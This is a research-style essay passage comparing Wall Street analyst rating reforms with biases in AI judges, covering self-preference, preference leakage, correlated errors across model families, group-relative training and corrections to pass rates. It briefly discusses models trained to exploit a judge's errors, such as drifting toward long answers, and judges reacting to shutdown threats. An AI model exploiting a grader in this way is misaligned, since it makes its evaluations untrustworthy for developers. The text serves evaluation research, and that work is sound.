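*Changes in Recommendation Rating Systems, Analyst Optimism, and Investor Response* (Tseng and Wilson, 2019) studied ratings around mergers and share offerings, when an analyst's employer has the most to gain from optimism. After the reforms, optimism fell mainly at firms that had switched to three categories, and the effect was generally stronger for analysts with more serious conflicts of interest. A shorter scale could have this effect because it removes a polite way to express doubt. An analyst using five categories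 can lower a rating from "strong buy" to "buy" and still recommend the stock, while an analyst using three has to go from "buy" to "hold".

Other reforms may explain what looks like an effect of the new scale, though. All but one of the firms that signed the settlement switched to three categories straight away, and Tseng and Wilson acknowledge that for these firms the effect of the scale is very hard to separate from that of the other reforms. Among the remaining firms, those that chose a new scale may also have been the most willing to change in other ways.

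If a rater is honest, reducing the number of categories only loses detail. If companies' quality is evenly distributed from 0 to 1, a reader who estimates a company's quality from its category alone will make errors with a standard deviation of 0.058 with five equal categories and 0.096 with three.

By naming certain stocks "top picks", analysts restored some of the detail that the three-category scale had removed. *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* (Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues, 2020) examined 3,563 picks by 113 brokerages between 1999 and 2016. Institutional Investor reports that the picks were more likely to be investment banking clients, which suggests favouritism, but that they were also better investments than ordinary buys. Institutions were less likely to buy the bad picks, while individual investors didn't tell good from bad. After a bad pick, share prices reacted less to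 the analyst's ratings over the following year, and the analyst was more likely to end up at a lower-ranked brokerage.

### Merrill Lynch's quota

In May 2008 Merrill told its analysts to rate at least 20% of their stocks "underperform", at most 70% "buy" and at most 30% "neutral". Sell ratings then averaged 5.5% across Wall Street, according to Bloomberg's *Merrill Analysts to Rate 20% of Stocks 'Underperform'* (2008). Merrill had about 12% and Goldman Sachs 15%. Candace Browning, Merrill's head of research, told Bloomberg that about 37% of stocks fall in a given year. In InvestmentNews' *Merrill overhauls stock rating system*, she said the limits would bring analysts' ratings closer to historical returns. Merrill probably had a commercial motive too. One investment manager told Bloomberg that the firm was courting hedge funds, which pay large commissions and want shares to bet against.

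The 30% cap on neutral ratings stopped analysts from overusing the middle of the scale, but it also helped keep buy ratings common. An analyst who rated only the minimum 20% of stocks "underperform" had to rate at least half "buy".

Merrill's definitions also made the quota easier to meet. The limits applied to each "coverage cluster", the group of related stocks that an analyst or team covers. According to Investment Executive, "underperform" could mean a stock that the analyst expected to rise, as long as it was among the least attractive in its cluster, so an analyst could fill the quota without predicting that any share would fall. Investment Executive's *Analyst recommendations now subject to review* reports that HSBC had a stricter policy, telling its analysts to publish as many negative recommendations as positive ones.

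Merrill's system began on June 2, 2008, a few months before the worst of the financial crisis. The system is hard to judge because even 20% is too few sells in a year when most shares fall. Other brokers evidently didn't follow. CJR (2009), a journalism review, cites New York Times figures showing that analysts said "buy" or "hold" about 95% of the time at the top of the market and still rarely said "sell" in November 2008. Sells were still only about 5% of the S&P 500 ratings that Butters counted in 2026.

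In theory, a quota cancels any optimism that applies equally to every company. The analyst in Crawford and Sobel's model wants investors to overestimate each company by the same amount. A quota fixes the average rating, so the analyst can raise one company's rating only by lowering another's, and does best by ranking the companies in their true order.

A forced distribution doesn't stop an analyst from favouring one company over another. Suppose an analyst covers two companies with qualities of 0.4 and 0.6 and must rate one "hold" and the other "buy", which investors take to mean 0.25 and 0.75. If the analyst wants investors to overestimate both by 0.05, the best choice is to rate the stronger company "buy". But if the weaker company is a client, and the analyst wants investors to overestimate it by 0.3 and be right about the other, the best choice is to swap the ratings.

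- In the honest order, the investors' estimates miss the analyst's targets of 0.7 and 0.6 by 0.45 and 0.15. The squares of these add up to 0.225.
- With the ratings swapped, they miss by 0.05 and 0.35, and the squares add up to 0.125.

An analyst under a quota prefers to swap the ratings of a client and a better company whenever the extra favour toward the client is larger than the difference in quality. The better company then loses its "buy" to the client. Similarly, a quota would remove any leniency an AI judge shows to all answers alike, but not a preference for long or flattering ones.

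### Asking a language model to spread its ratings

Rilke and Sliwka tested whether GPT-5-mini would follow a distribution when told to. The model rated the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies, one per prompt. Some prompts used ordinary labels, from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". Others told the model to give a 1 to executives in the worst fifth, a 2 to those in the next fifth and so on, which should have put 20% in each category. It gave a 1 to one of the 501 executives (0.2%) and a 2 to 3.4%. The instruction raised the average rating from 3.41 to 3.57, although an even split would have averaged 3.

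Merrill's analysts could count their own ratings to see whether they had met the quota. GPT-5-mini was given one executive at a time, with no record of the others, so nothing enforced the distribution described in the prompt.

Rilke and Sliwka then put three or five randomly chosen executives in each prompt. The ratings became more varied, but mostly because the model gave more high ones. Even with five per prompt and the instruction about fifths, only 0.8% of executives (four people) got a 1, and the average rose by a further 0.11 points.

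Results were better for the job applications that GPT-5-mini had written at five levels of quality. When the model saw five at once and had to sort them into fifths, it gave each rating to about 20% of the applications. It was also less lenient than when it rated the same applications one at a time. The average rating fell by 0.27 points with ordinary labels and by 0.49 with fifths.

A correct distribution doesn't guarantee correct ratings. A judge that assigned the five ratings at random, each to 20% of the applications, would match the target perfectly and be wrong by an average of 1.6 levels. A judge that gave everything a 3 would be wrong by only 1.2. Rilke and Sliwka therefore also measured how far GPT-5-mini's ratings were from the intended levels, on average:

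| Applications in each prompt | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Fifths | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Showing five applications at once cut the error by a fifth to a third. The instruction about fifths reduced the error by only 0.013 levels on average, which could easily be chance. When the model rated applications in groups of five, its ratings were better distributed with fifths than with ordinary labels, but no more accurate.

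Rilke and Sliwka think the results were better for the applications than for the executives because the applications' quality was easier to judge. Having all the evidence in the prompt may also have helped, since the model had to rely on its training data for the executives. And because the applications differed widely by design, a random group of five usually included both good and bad ones. Real applications for the same job might be more alike, and real recruiters might not agree with the intended quality levels of the applications the model wrote.

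The typing task from the bonus experiment also suggests that a model can follow a distribution if the prompt describes the whole population. The prompt gave the average and spread of all workers' results, and GPT-5-mini sorted the workers into fifths well even when they were presented one at a time, with no sign of leniency or central tendency. With the ordinary labels, it still put 56.5% of them in the middle category, since the statistics showed how a worker compared with others but not what counted as meeting expectations.

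### Pairwise comparison and the length of the scale

In the simplest side-by-side rating, a judge sees two answers and picks the better one. A judge that adds a point to every score adds it to both answers, so its leniency doesn't affect the choice. GDPval-AA, the benchmark of office tasks, uses such comparisons. Like reward models, however, they show only the differences between answers, so a model can win every comparison with poor answers if its rivals' answers are worse.

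Comparisons also introduce errors that single scores don't have. In Yang and colleagues' test of self-preference, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared pairs of other models' answers, and in about 16% of pairs its choice depended on which answer came first. The answers in each pair had similar scores, which made choosing harder. Li and colleagues, in their study of grading scales, cite research in which leading judges failed to keep consistent preferences in about a quarter of difficult cases. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no ranking fits its choices. Comparing every pair also takes many judgments, since 100 answers make 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

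Side-by-side comparison does not remove favouritism either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight medical judges each ranked all the answers to a question side by side, yet each placed its own answers higher than the other judges did. Similarly, an analyst who must fill a quota for each rating can still favour a client.

Changing the length of the scale is a milder intervention. Li and colleagues compared models with graduate students by having both groups score 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Overall, the models' scores were closest to the students' on the scale from 0 to 5. This doesn't show that fewer categories are better, because raters could use fractions, such as 3.7, on all three scales. Agreement was also worst on the scale from 0 to 10, whereas it would have been worst on the scale from 0 to 100 if shorter scales were always better. The best scale differed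 between tasks too, and each of the six tasks supplied only 25 items.

The same models also scored many more items without the students. A model's scores on different scales agreed closely for tasks with fairly definite answers, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but much less for summaries and open-ended conversation. For those less definite tasks, changing the scale's length can change which answers a judge prefers, not just their scores.

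### Training that grades on a curve

Some reinforcement learning already grades on a curve. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the language model writes several answers to the same question, a reward model or other grader scores them, and the algorithm converts each score to a relative one:

relative score = (score − group mean) / group spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose four answers get 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93. Their mean is 0.915 and their standard deviation is 0.0112, so the relative scores are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, and give the same relative scores. Subtracting the mean removes any constant leniency and dividing by the spread removes any uniform compression, so a developer who trains this way doesn't need to correct for either.

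The division also magnifies noise. Suppose the noise in a grader's scores has a standard deviation of 0.2. Early in training, the quality of the answers to a question might have a standard deviation of 1, so noise makes up about 4% of the variance in their scores. Later, when the model answers nearly every question well, the standard deviation of quality might fall to 0.1, and noise then makes up 80%. The algorithm rescales both groups of scores to the same spread, so it adjusts the model about as strongly in the second case, even though most of the variation is noise.

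Random errors tend to cancel out over many questions, but a consistent preference does not. If the four answers that scored from 0.90 to 0.93 are equally correct and differ only in length, training pushes the model towards long answers as strongly as it would otherwise push it towards correct ones. This uneven inflation has more influence as the model improves and the real differences between its answers shrink.

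Developers can subtract the mean score without dividing by the spread. This still removes constant leniency and keeps small differences small. But compression matters again, because it weakens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### When the whole batch is good or unsafe

A quota can show which items in a batch are best, but not how good the batch is. Suppose a tester fails the worst 20% of each model's answers. A model that is right 92.5% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time will both score 80%, and neither score will change from year to year, however much the model improves. Applying the quota to all the answers together would preserve the difference between the two models, but it still couldn't show whether both were good enough to release.

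Analysts seem to lose information this way even without a formal quota. Bhattacharya, Shon and Zhang (2019), in *Rating on a Curve*, found that the best company in a strong group gets a lower rating than it otherwise would, and the worst company in a weak group gets a higher one. This could mislead an investor choosing between a carmaker and a bank, which different analysts probably cover, though it may not matter to one choosing between two carmakers.

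A quota can be right overall and still be wrong for most batches. Suppose that 20% of all answers are unsafe, and a judge that ranks answers perfectly must reject exactly one in every batch of five. If the answers arrive at random, only 41% of batches will contain exactly one unsafe answer. Another 33% will contain none, so the judge must reject a safe answer, and 26% will contain two or more, so it must pass at least one unsafe answer. It will misjudge 13% of all answers. With batches of 100 and a quota of 20, it will misjudge only about 3%. Quotas cause far fewer errors in large, mixed batches, provided that the overall share of unsafe answers is known and stays the same.

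Group-relative training uses small groups of answers to a single question, so whole groups often deserve the same grade. Suppose a model writes 16 good answers to an easy question, and a pass-or-fail judge passes 96% of good answers. If the judge passes all 16, the scores have no spread, and the training software must treat the relative scores as zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, which does no harm. But if the judge's errors are independent, there is a 48% chance that it wrongly fails at least one answer. If it fails exactly one, the other 15 get a relative score of +0.26 each and the failed answer gets −3.87, so training pushes the model strongly away from a good answer.

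A group in which every answer is unsafe is more worrying. If four dangerous answers score 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, the least dangerous gets a relative score of +1.34, as much as the best of four excellent answers would, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. Rewarding the best of a bad group is sometimes useful, as when a model that can't yet solve a maths problem learns from the attempt that got furthest. But the right response to a dangerous request may be a refusal, and if the group contains no refusal, the algorithm can't reinforce one.

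A developer could withhold positive relative scores from unsafe answers. The judge would then have to decide whether each answer is unsafe in itself, and a judge that is too lenient would let some unsafe answers through.

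## Separating the rater from those who gain by a high rating

A quota changes the ratings without removing the rater's reasons for inflating them. The best-known reforms of stock research tried to remove one of those reasons by separating analysts from the investment bankers who profited from their optimism.

### The 2002 rules and the Global Settlement

Regulators alleged that bankers had influenced which companies analysts covered and had implicitly promised favourable research to prospective clients, sometimes with the analysts present at the sales pitch. Industry-wide rules in May 2002 barred bankers from supervising analysts or approving their reports. The rules also barred firms from offering favourable research to win business or paying an analyst for a specific banking deal. According to GAO, amendments in July 2003 also barred firms from retaliating against analysts who criticised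 a banking client.

The Global Settlement was stricter but bound only the firms that signed it, ten in 2003 and two more in 2004. They paid over $1.4 billion in penalties and other payments. The settlement barred them from tying analysts' pay to banking revenue even indirectly, so they could not get round the ban on paying analysts for deals by giving them a share of the banking department's profits. Bankers could no longer have any say in which companies analysts covered. Bankers and analysts had to work in physically separate places and could communicate only in specified circumstances. The firms also had to buy research from independent firms and give it to their customers, though for most of them this requirement ended in July 2009.

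Much of this is still in force, though the settlement's own terms are not. In 2010 a court removed most of the terms that duplicated industry rules. In 2015 FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, adopted Rule 2241 on analysts' conflicts of interest. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) cites that rule in explaining why the agency agreed in December 2025 to end the remaining terms. A federal judge approved the change for Merrill Lynch on December 16, according to NYU Law's record of the case.

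In *Time to Move On*, Robert Cook, FINRA's president, points out that Rule 2241 covers more than 250 firms besides those that settled. The rule still bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and bars analysts from soliciting banking business. The main safeguard lost is chaperoning, which required a third person to be present whenever bankers and analysts communicated. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) lists contacts that the banks considered harmless, such as a banker listening silently to an analyst's call with a company's managers. An analyst might still find it harder to ask that company an awkward question with the banker on the line.

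Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, had opposed the change and cited an analyst who improperly solicited business before a planned share offering in 2014. Cook replies that this analyst's firm was not part of the settlement, that analysts at several firms that were part of it did the same, and that FINRA punished them all under its own rules. This suggests that neither set of rules reliably prevented such conduct. Cook has a stake in the argument, since FINRA wrote the rules that replaced the settlement.

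### Whether separation made analysts less optimistic

Guan, Lu and Wong compared analysts' recommendations from 1998 to 2001 with those from 2004 to 2007, leaving out the two years in which the reforms took effect. According to GAO's summary, analysts at the settling banks became less optimistic relative to other types of analyst. Another study in GAO's review examined whether recommendations matched the share values implied by analysts' own earnings forecasts. Analysts tended to recommend shares that looked expensive by that measure before October 2000, and shares that looked cheap after the reforms. The studies' findings differed on whether recommendations had become more profitable to follow and whether forecasts had become more accurate.

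Simply comparing ratings from before and after the reforms would overstate the reforms' effect. Share prices collapsed in between, so analysts who had honestly lost faith in internet companies would look the same as analysts freed from pressure. The disclosure rule and the shorter rating scales also came in at about the same time.

Comparing analysts who rated the same company at the same time avoids much of this problem. For example, a bank's analyst might rate a client 4.5 out of 5 when the median analyst rates it 4.0, then rate it 3.6 after the crash, when the median is 3.5. The analyst's rating has fallen by 0.9 points, mostly because everyone thinks less of the company, but the favouritism has fallen by 80%, from 0.5 points to 0.1.

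In *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (2017), Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller used this measure for recommendations from 1998 to 2009. They counted a company as a client if the bank had underwritten its shares or debt or advised it on a merger. They found that favouritism towards clients fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks in the settlement. It remained strong at other banks, although the 2002 rules applied to them too. The switch to three categories didn't explain the difference.

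This is good evidence that the settlement had an effect the industry rules didn't, but the reason is less clear. The 12 banks had to separate their departments more strictly, and they had also just been through a humiliating investigation. Larocque attributes the change to banks expecting worse consequences for biased ratings, which is closer to deterrence than to separation. At these banks, only analysts hired before the settlement still favoured clients, whereas at the other banks both old and new analysts did. The 12 banks may have changed whom they hired or how they trained new analysts.

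A comparison across countries gives weaker support. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2017) examined recommendations around mergers, on the premise that the settlement should have affected American analysts most. Over the 180 days around the announcement, the optimism of analysts with ties to the deal fell more in the United States than elsewhere. In the 90 days before it, the results were mixed.

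Changes in who worked as an analyst also make the settlement's effect on ratings harder to judge. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* cites a later finding by Guan, Lu and Wong that an exceptionally large number of star analysts left the profession after the settlement, because the banks had to change how they paid them. During the boom, stars had been the most optimistic analysts about the stocks their sister funds held. If the most optimistic analysts left, average ratings could have fallen without anyone changing their mind, and investors would also have lost some of the most skilled analysts.

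Some of the pressure may have moved, because the settlement cut analysts' ties to their current colleagues but not to future ones. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who cover banks and so might want a job at a company they rate. Their first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic for possible future employers, and their last was relatively pessimistic, which makes the forecast easier for the bank to beat. The pattern became stronger after the settlement, and analysts who showed it more strongly were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

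### Charging separately for research in Europe

A European reform targeted trading commissions, which probably contribute more to analysts' optimism than underwriting does. Fund managers had usually paid for research through the commissions on their trades. From January 2018, EU rules called MiFID II required brokers to charge for research separately. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, gives two reasons for the rule: fund managers might choose a broker for its research even if another would execute the trade better, and analysts who earn money from trades have a reason to encourage trading.

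*MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research* (Lang, Pinto and Sul, 2019) compared European companies with American ones, which MiFID II did not cover. European companies lost analysts, especially large companies that had many. The analysts who remained followed fewer companies and made more accurate forecasts.

Optimism also fell, partly because the analysts who dropped companies had been more optimistic than average. Those who stayed gave more hold and sell ratings. Separate charging could have reduced optimism by removing the reward for extra trades, or by making fund managers unwilling to pay for poor research. Either would help investors, but only removing the reward is separation in the Global Settlement's sense.

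The EU later relaxed the rule because it worried about losing research, especially on small companies. In 2021 it let fund managers pay jointly for trading and research on smaller companies, and a 2024 law extended this to companies of any size. Britain, which kept the rule after leaving the EU, also allowed joint payments again in 2024.

### What there is to separate for a machine

An AI judge can have ties to the work it grades, even though it has no bonus to lose. The prompt may reveal who wrote the work or what depends on the score. The judge may have learned from the same data as the model it is grading. A developer may be training a model to score highly with that judge, or may own both the model and the judge.

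Separation can remove a rater's motive to give high ratings, but a judge that is lenient because of its training has no such motive. Its tie to the model it rates can still distort the score, by giving it an irrelevant cue or by making it repeat that model's mistakes. Where this happens, cutting the tie should still help.

### Blind judging

The earlier experiments give little reason to hide the consequences of a score from the judge. Telling GPT-5-mini that a worker's pay depended on its rating made no difference, and threatening other models with shutdown had a small effect that was hard to interpret. There is better evidence for hiding who wrote the work.

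In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of labels without the confounding effect of writing style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Since the models wrote nothing, a judge could not recognise or prefer its own prose.

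Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 4.88 against 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. The average self-preference fell to 0.003 points, practically zero, though individual judges still differed considerably in how they treated their own selections.

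Chae and colleagues next took pairs of selections that a judge had rated about equally, one made by the judge and one by another model, and added a label. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another language model's about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores when the label said the selection was their own.

This seems to conflict with the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, in which adding the models' names slightly reduced self-preference. The results may differ because a model can't always identify its own name, whereas the phrase "your own selection" is unambiguous. We would expect the label effect from a judge with an interest in its own success, but it could also come from imitating people, who often overrate their own work.

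A model's reputation can also affect how judges rate text labelled with its name. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that labelling a text as Claude's raised its ratings and labelling it as Gemini's lowered them, regardless of which model wrote it. The labels shifted the share of votes for the best text by up to 50 percentage points, but quality ratings by at most 12.

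Hiding such labels takes almost no effort and removes a cue unrelated to quality. It should do little about general leniency, though, because the two labels moved scores in opposite directions, and a judge that overrates everything will still overrate anonymous work.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. Developers often train a new model (the student) on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model or a closely related one then judges the student, it may reward habits that the student copied from the stronger model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this problem.

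They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers. The three teachers then compared the students' answers to new questions. The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge than it does on average with the two teachers being compared:

leakage = (win rate with own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

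Li and colleagues average this over the two students in each pair. If two students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means each wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other student's teacher judges.

The closer the relationship, the higher the score was for the GPT-4o and Gemini students:

| Relationship of the judge to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
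|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but another series | 2.8% |

The last row may overstate how effective distance is, because its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker. A judge that often chooses at random gives both students win rates near 50%, so its leakage score is low however it was trained.

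Hiding names would not have prevented the leakage. The judges did no better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers. But a small text classifier was right 82% of the time about which of the three students had written an answer, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. Having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which is the best evidence that separation can reduce a bias that involves no motive. In a separate test, adding an instruction to the judge's prompt did not help.

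Leakage also depended on how the student learned. It was 23.6% when the student copied the teacher's answers and 5.2% when it first learned from answers written by people and then from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers.

GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage towards their own students, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7% for the two small models tested. It may be that neither favoured its student, but the score can't confirm this because it only detects disagreement between judges. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrated GPT-4o's student because of its style, the score would still be about zero.

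The three teachers date from 2024, and in most experiments each student learned from only one of them. When Li and colleagues mixed in answers from other sources, leakage rose with the teacher's share of the training data, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Real developers also mix many sources and seldom disclose them, so it is hard to be sure that a judge is unrelated to the model it grades.

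### Whether judges from different families share their errors

Using a judge from another company helps only as far as the two companies' models make different mistakes. The leading ones often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs with known labels. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean that they erred independently. The usual formula for the number of independent judges to which a panel is equivalent is

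equivalent number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

where *n* is the size of the panel. For these three judges, it gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

Among the six leading models tested, the average correlation between judges from different companies (0.42) was about the same as among the three Gemini models (0.40). Between a leading model and a small open one, it was only 0.07. A panel of six leading and five small models was therefore equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six alone. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, and the mixed panel's majority verdict was right slightly less often than that of a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok (91.5% against 93.3%). On a second set of pairs, about safety, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

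Wrong labels could account for some of the correlation. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong and that each of three judges independently misjudges 3.4% of the pairs. Each judge will then disagree with about 8% of the labels, and these disagreements will have a correlation of 0.56, even though the judges' real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong labels only on the small models, which make so many mistakes that a few wrong labels hardly matter. Wrong labels could explain the correlation of 0.60 on the safety pairs only if nearly a quarter of those labels were wrong, which is less plausible unless people often disagree about what is safe.

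Other research suggests that models really do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice tests with one right and three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would produce some agreement even between unrelated models. But more accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies, and on this test accuracy predicted agreement better than coming from the same company did.

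Judges can also share a tendency to rate too harshly. Rao and Callison-Burch found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a model built to choose among fixed answers, and that both kinds of judge rated work lower than people did. A second opinion from either kind would have made a low rating look better supported than it was.

The case for separation is therefore stronger for cues and inherited style than for mistakes in general. Replacing a student model's teacher with an unrelated judge removes the teacher's favouritism towards its student, but it doesn't make the new judge independent. Agreement among three leading models is thus much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

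### Keeping a judge out of training

A developer can also train a model with one judge and test it with another, so that the model isn't trained to exploit the second judge's errors. How well this works depends on the same correlation.

In the earlier example, the best of 16 answers had an expected score of 2.50 from the first judge and 1.25, its expected quality, from a second judge with independent errors. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*, the second judge repeats that share of the first one's overrating, and its expected score is 1.25 + 1.25*r*. A correlation of 0.07 gives 1.34, so the second judge removes nearly all the inflation. A correlation of 0.56 gives 1.95, and it removes less than half. (These correlations come from verdicts about pairs, so they are only a rough guide to judges that give scores.)

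In Zhou's experiment with maths answers, the two judges kept out of training overrated the answers less than the judge used in training did, but a developer who relied on them would still have thought the model had improved.

A judge can also lose its independence gradually. If a developer produces 16 versions of a model and releases the one that the held-out judge scores highest, the judge has become part of the selection process, even though no version was trained on its scores. The developer then needs another judge, or preferably people, to check the chosen version.

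### A developer that grades its own model

The remaining tie is ownership, the closest parallel to a bank whose analysts rate its clients. Kim and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that it matters. They marked models' answers against those of another model, as a judge without the correct solutions might. Each judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Each judge also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

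A company could avoid this error by using another company's judge, but it would still decide which judge to use, how to word the prompt and which results to publish. Those choices can inflate a score even if no judge favours any company. Suppose a company tries five reasonable combinations of judge and prompt, which shift its model's score at random with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Judges differ so much in severity that the true spread could easily be wider.

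The Global Settlement stopped bankers from deciding which companies analysts covered. A developer could likewise commit to the judge, the prompt and the list of results to publish before anyone sees a score, or leave those decisions to an outside evaluator. But an evaluator that the developer can replace after a bad result would have much the same reason to be generous as an analyst who depends on a company for business.

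## Calibration audits and corrected scores

Regulators separated analysts from bankers to make ratings less biased. The alternative is to have readers correct for the bias, which works only if they know its size.

### Investors who discount ratings

Some investors already correct analysts' ratings. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, compared large trades on the New York Stock Exchange, which they attribute to institutions, with small trades, which they attribute to individuals. Large traders bought after a "strong buy". According to an earlier version of the paper, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, large traders did not react to a "buy" and sold after a "hold", as if they read each label about one step lower. They also discounted good ratings more heavily when the analyst's firm had ties to the company's underwriter.

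Small traders bought after a "buy" and did nothing after a "hold", whether or not the analyst had such ties. They took the labels literally, and their trades earned abnormally low returns.

A published track record, such as the charts of past ratings that US brokers have had to print since 2002, could help small investors discount ratings too. It's hard to tell whether the charts made analysts more careful, because many other rules changed at the same time. Share prices reacted less to analysts' ratings after a bad "top pick", which suggests that a bad record reduces an analyst's influence.

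An automatic pipeline with a fixed pass mark is like a small investor who takes analysts' ratings at face value. If it releases any model that scores above 90%, it treats a 91% from a lenient judge the same as a 91% from a strict one, and it makes no allowance for a judge from the model's own developer. Adding a correction takes one line of code, but someone has to measure the judge's errors first.

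### Auditing and adjusting the judge

In October 2026 Google published a three-part method for auditing AI judges, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. The developer checks whether a judge gives the same output the same score on repeated runs, whether it agrees with human experts more often than chance, and whether other judges agree with it.

The comparison with human experts is the part that can reveal leniency. Chance-corrected agreement is

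(agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge in the earlier worked example, with a true positive rate of 96% and a true negative rate of 25%, agreed with humans on 90.7% of the better model's answers. A judge that passed answers at the same rate, but at random, would agree on 87.8%, so the first judge's agreement corrected for chance is only 0.24. A judge that passed everything would score 0. Either a lenient or a severe judge can have a low corrected score, so an audit should also report the true positive and true negative rates separately.

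Repeated runs are a weaker test. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, nine of the 12 judges met the usual standard of consistency with one run per essay and the other three needed two, but most of the 12 were far too harsh. Agreement between judges can also mislead, because leading models share many of their errors.

Google also recommends using a separate evaluator for each criterion, so that good formatting, for instance, doesn't raise the mark for accuracy. The essay audit tested a version of this on six inexpensive judges. Scoring each skill in a separate call roughly halved the effect of one overall impression on all the marks, and five of the six judges improved.

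If an audit finds a problem, the developer can try to fix the judge. *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, recommends checking a judge against 30 to 50 examples that people have rated, and trusting it only once it consistently agrees with their ratings. A random set of 40 answers from the study of code feedback would contain about three bad ones, far too few to estimate the true negative rate, so the developer would need to add bad answers deliberately.

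Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compared nine ways of reducing judges' biases, such as those involving style, length and order. The best method improved Claude Sonnet 4 by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 7.5, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro could have been due to chance. Even the best combination of judge and method agreed with the reference only 71% of the time, which leaves readers plenty of error to correct.

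### Correcting a pass rate

The judge in the worked example would pass 75% of answers if they were all bad and 96% if they were all good. Any pass rate it reports should lie between those two figures, and its position between them gives the true share of good answers. An observed 94.4% is 19.4 points above the bottom of a 21-point range, so about 92.4% of the answers are good. In general,

true share = (observed share + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

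Lee and colleagues trace this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who wanted to use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a condition is.

The correction removes the bias on average but magnifies every other error. Dividing by 0.21 turns a one-point error in the observed share into an error of nearly five points in the corrected share. If the observed share were 97%, just above the judge's supposed maximum, the formula would give an impossible 105%.

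Errors in estimating the judge's rates affect the corrected score too. If the true positive rate were 95% instead of 96%, the corrected score would be 97.0% instead of 92.4%. The true negative rate matters much less here because the model gives few bad answers. Raising that rate from 25% to 30% changes the corrected score by only 1.4 points.

The formula also corrects only the total. It doesn't show which of the passed answers are bad, so it can correct a benchmark score but can't fix a filter for training data.

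### How many human labels the correction needs

To estimate a judge's two rates, a developer needs an anchor set, a fixed set of items with trusted human scores. The rates are uncertain if the anchor set is small, and an honest margin of error has to include that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues therefore add three sources of variance:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *s*)² × *N*(1 − *N*)/*m*₀ + *s*² × *P*(1 − *P*)/*m*₁] / (*P* + *N* − 1)²

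Here *p* is the observed pass rate on *n* test answers, *s* is the corrected share, and *P* and *N* are the true positive and true negative rates. The anchor set contains *m*₁ good answers and *m*₀ bad ones. The first term shrinks as the judge marks more test answers, which takes little effort, but the other two shrink only if people label more anchor answers.

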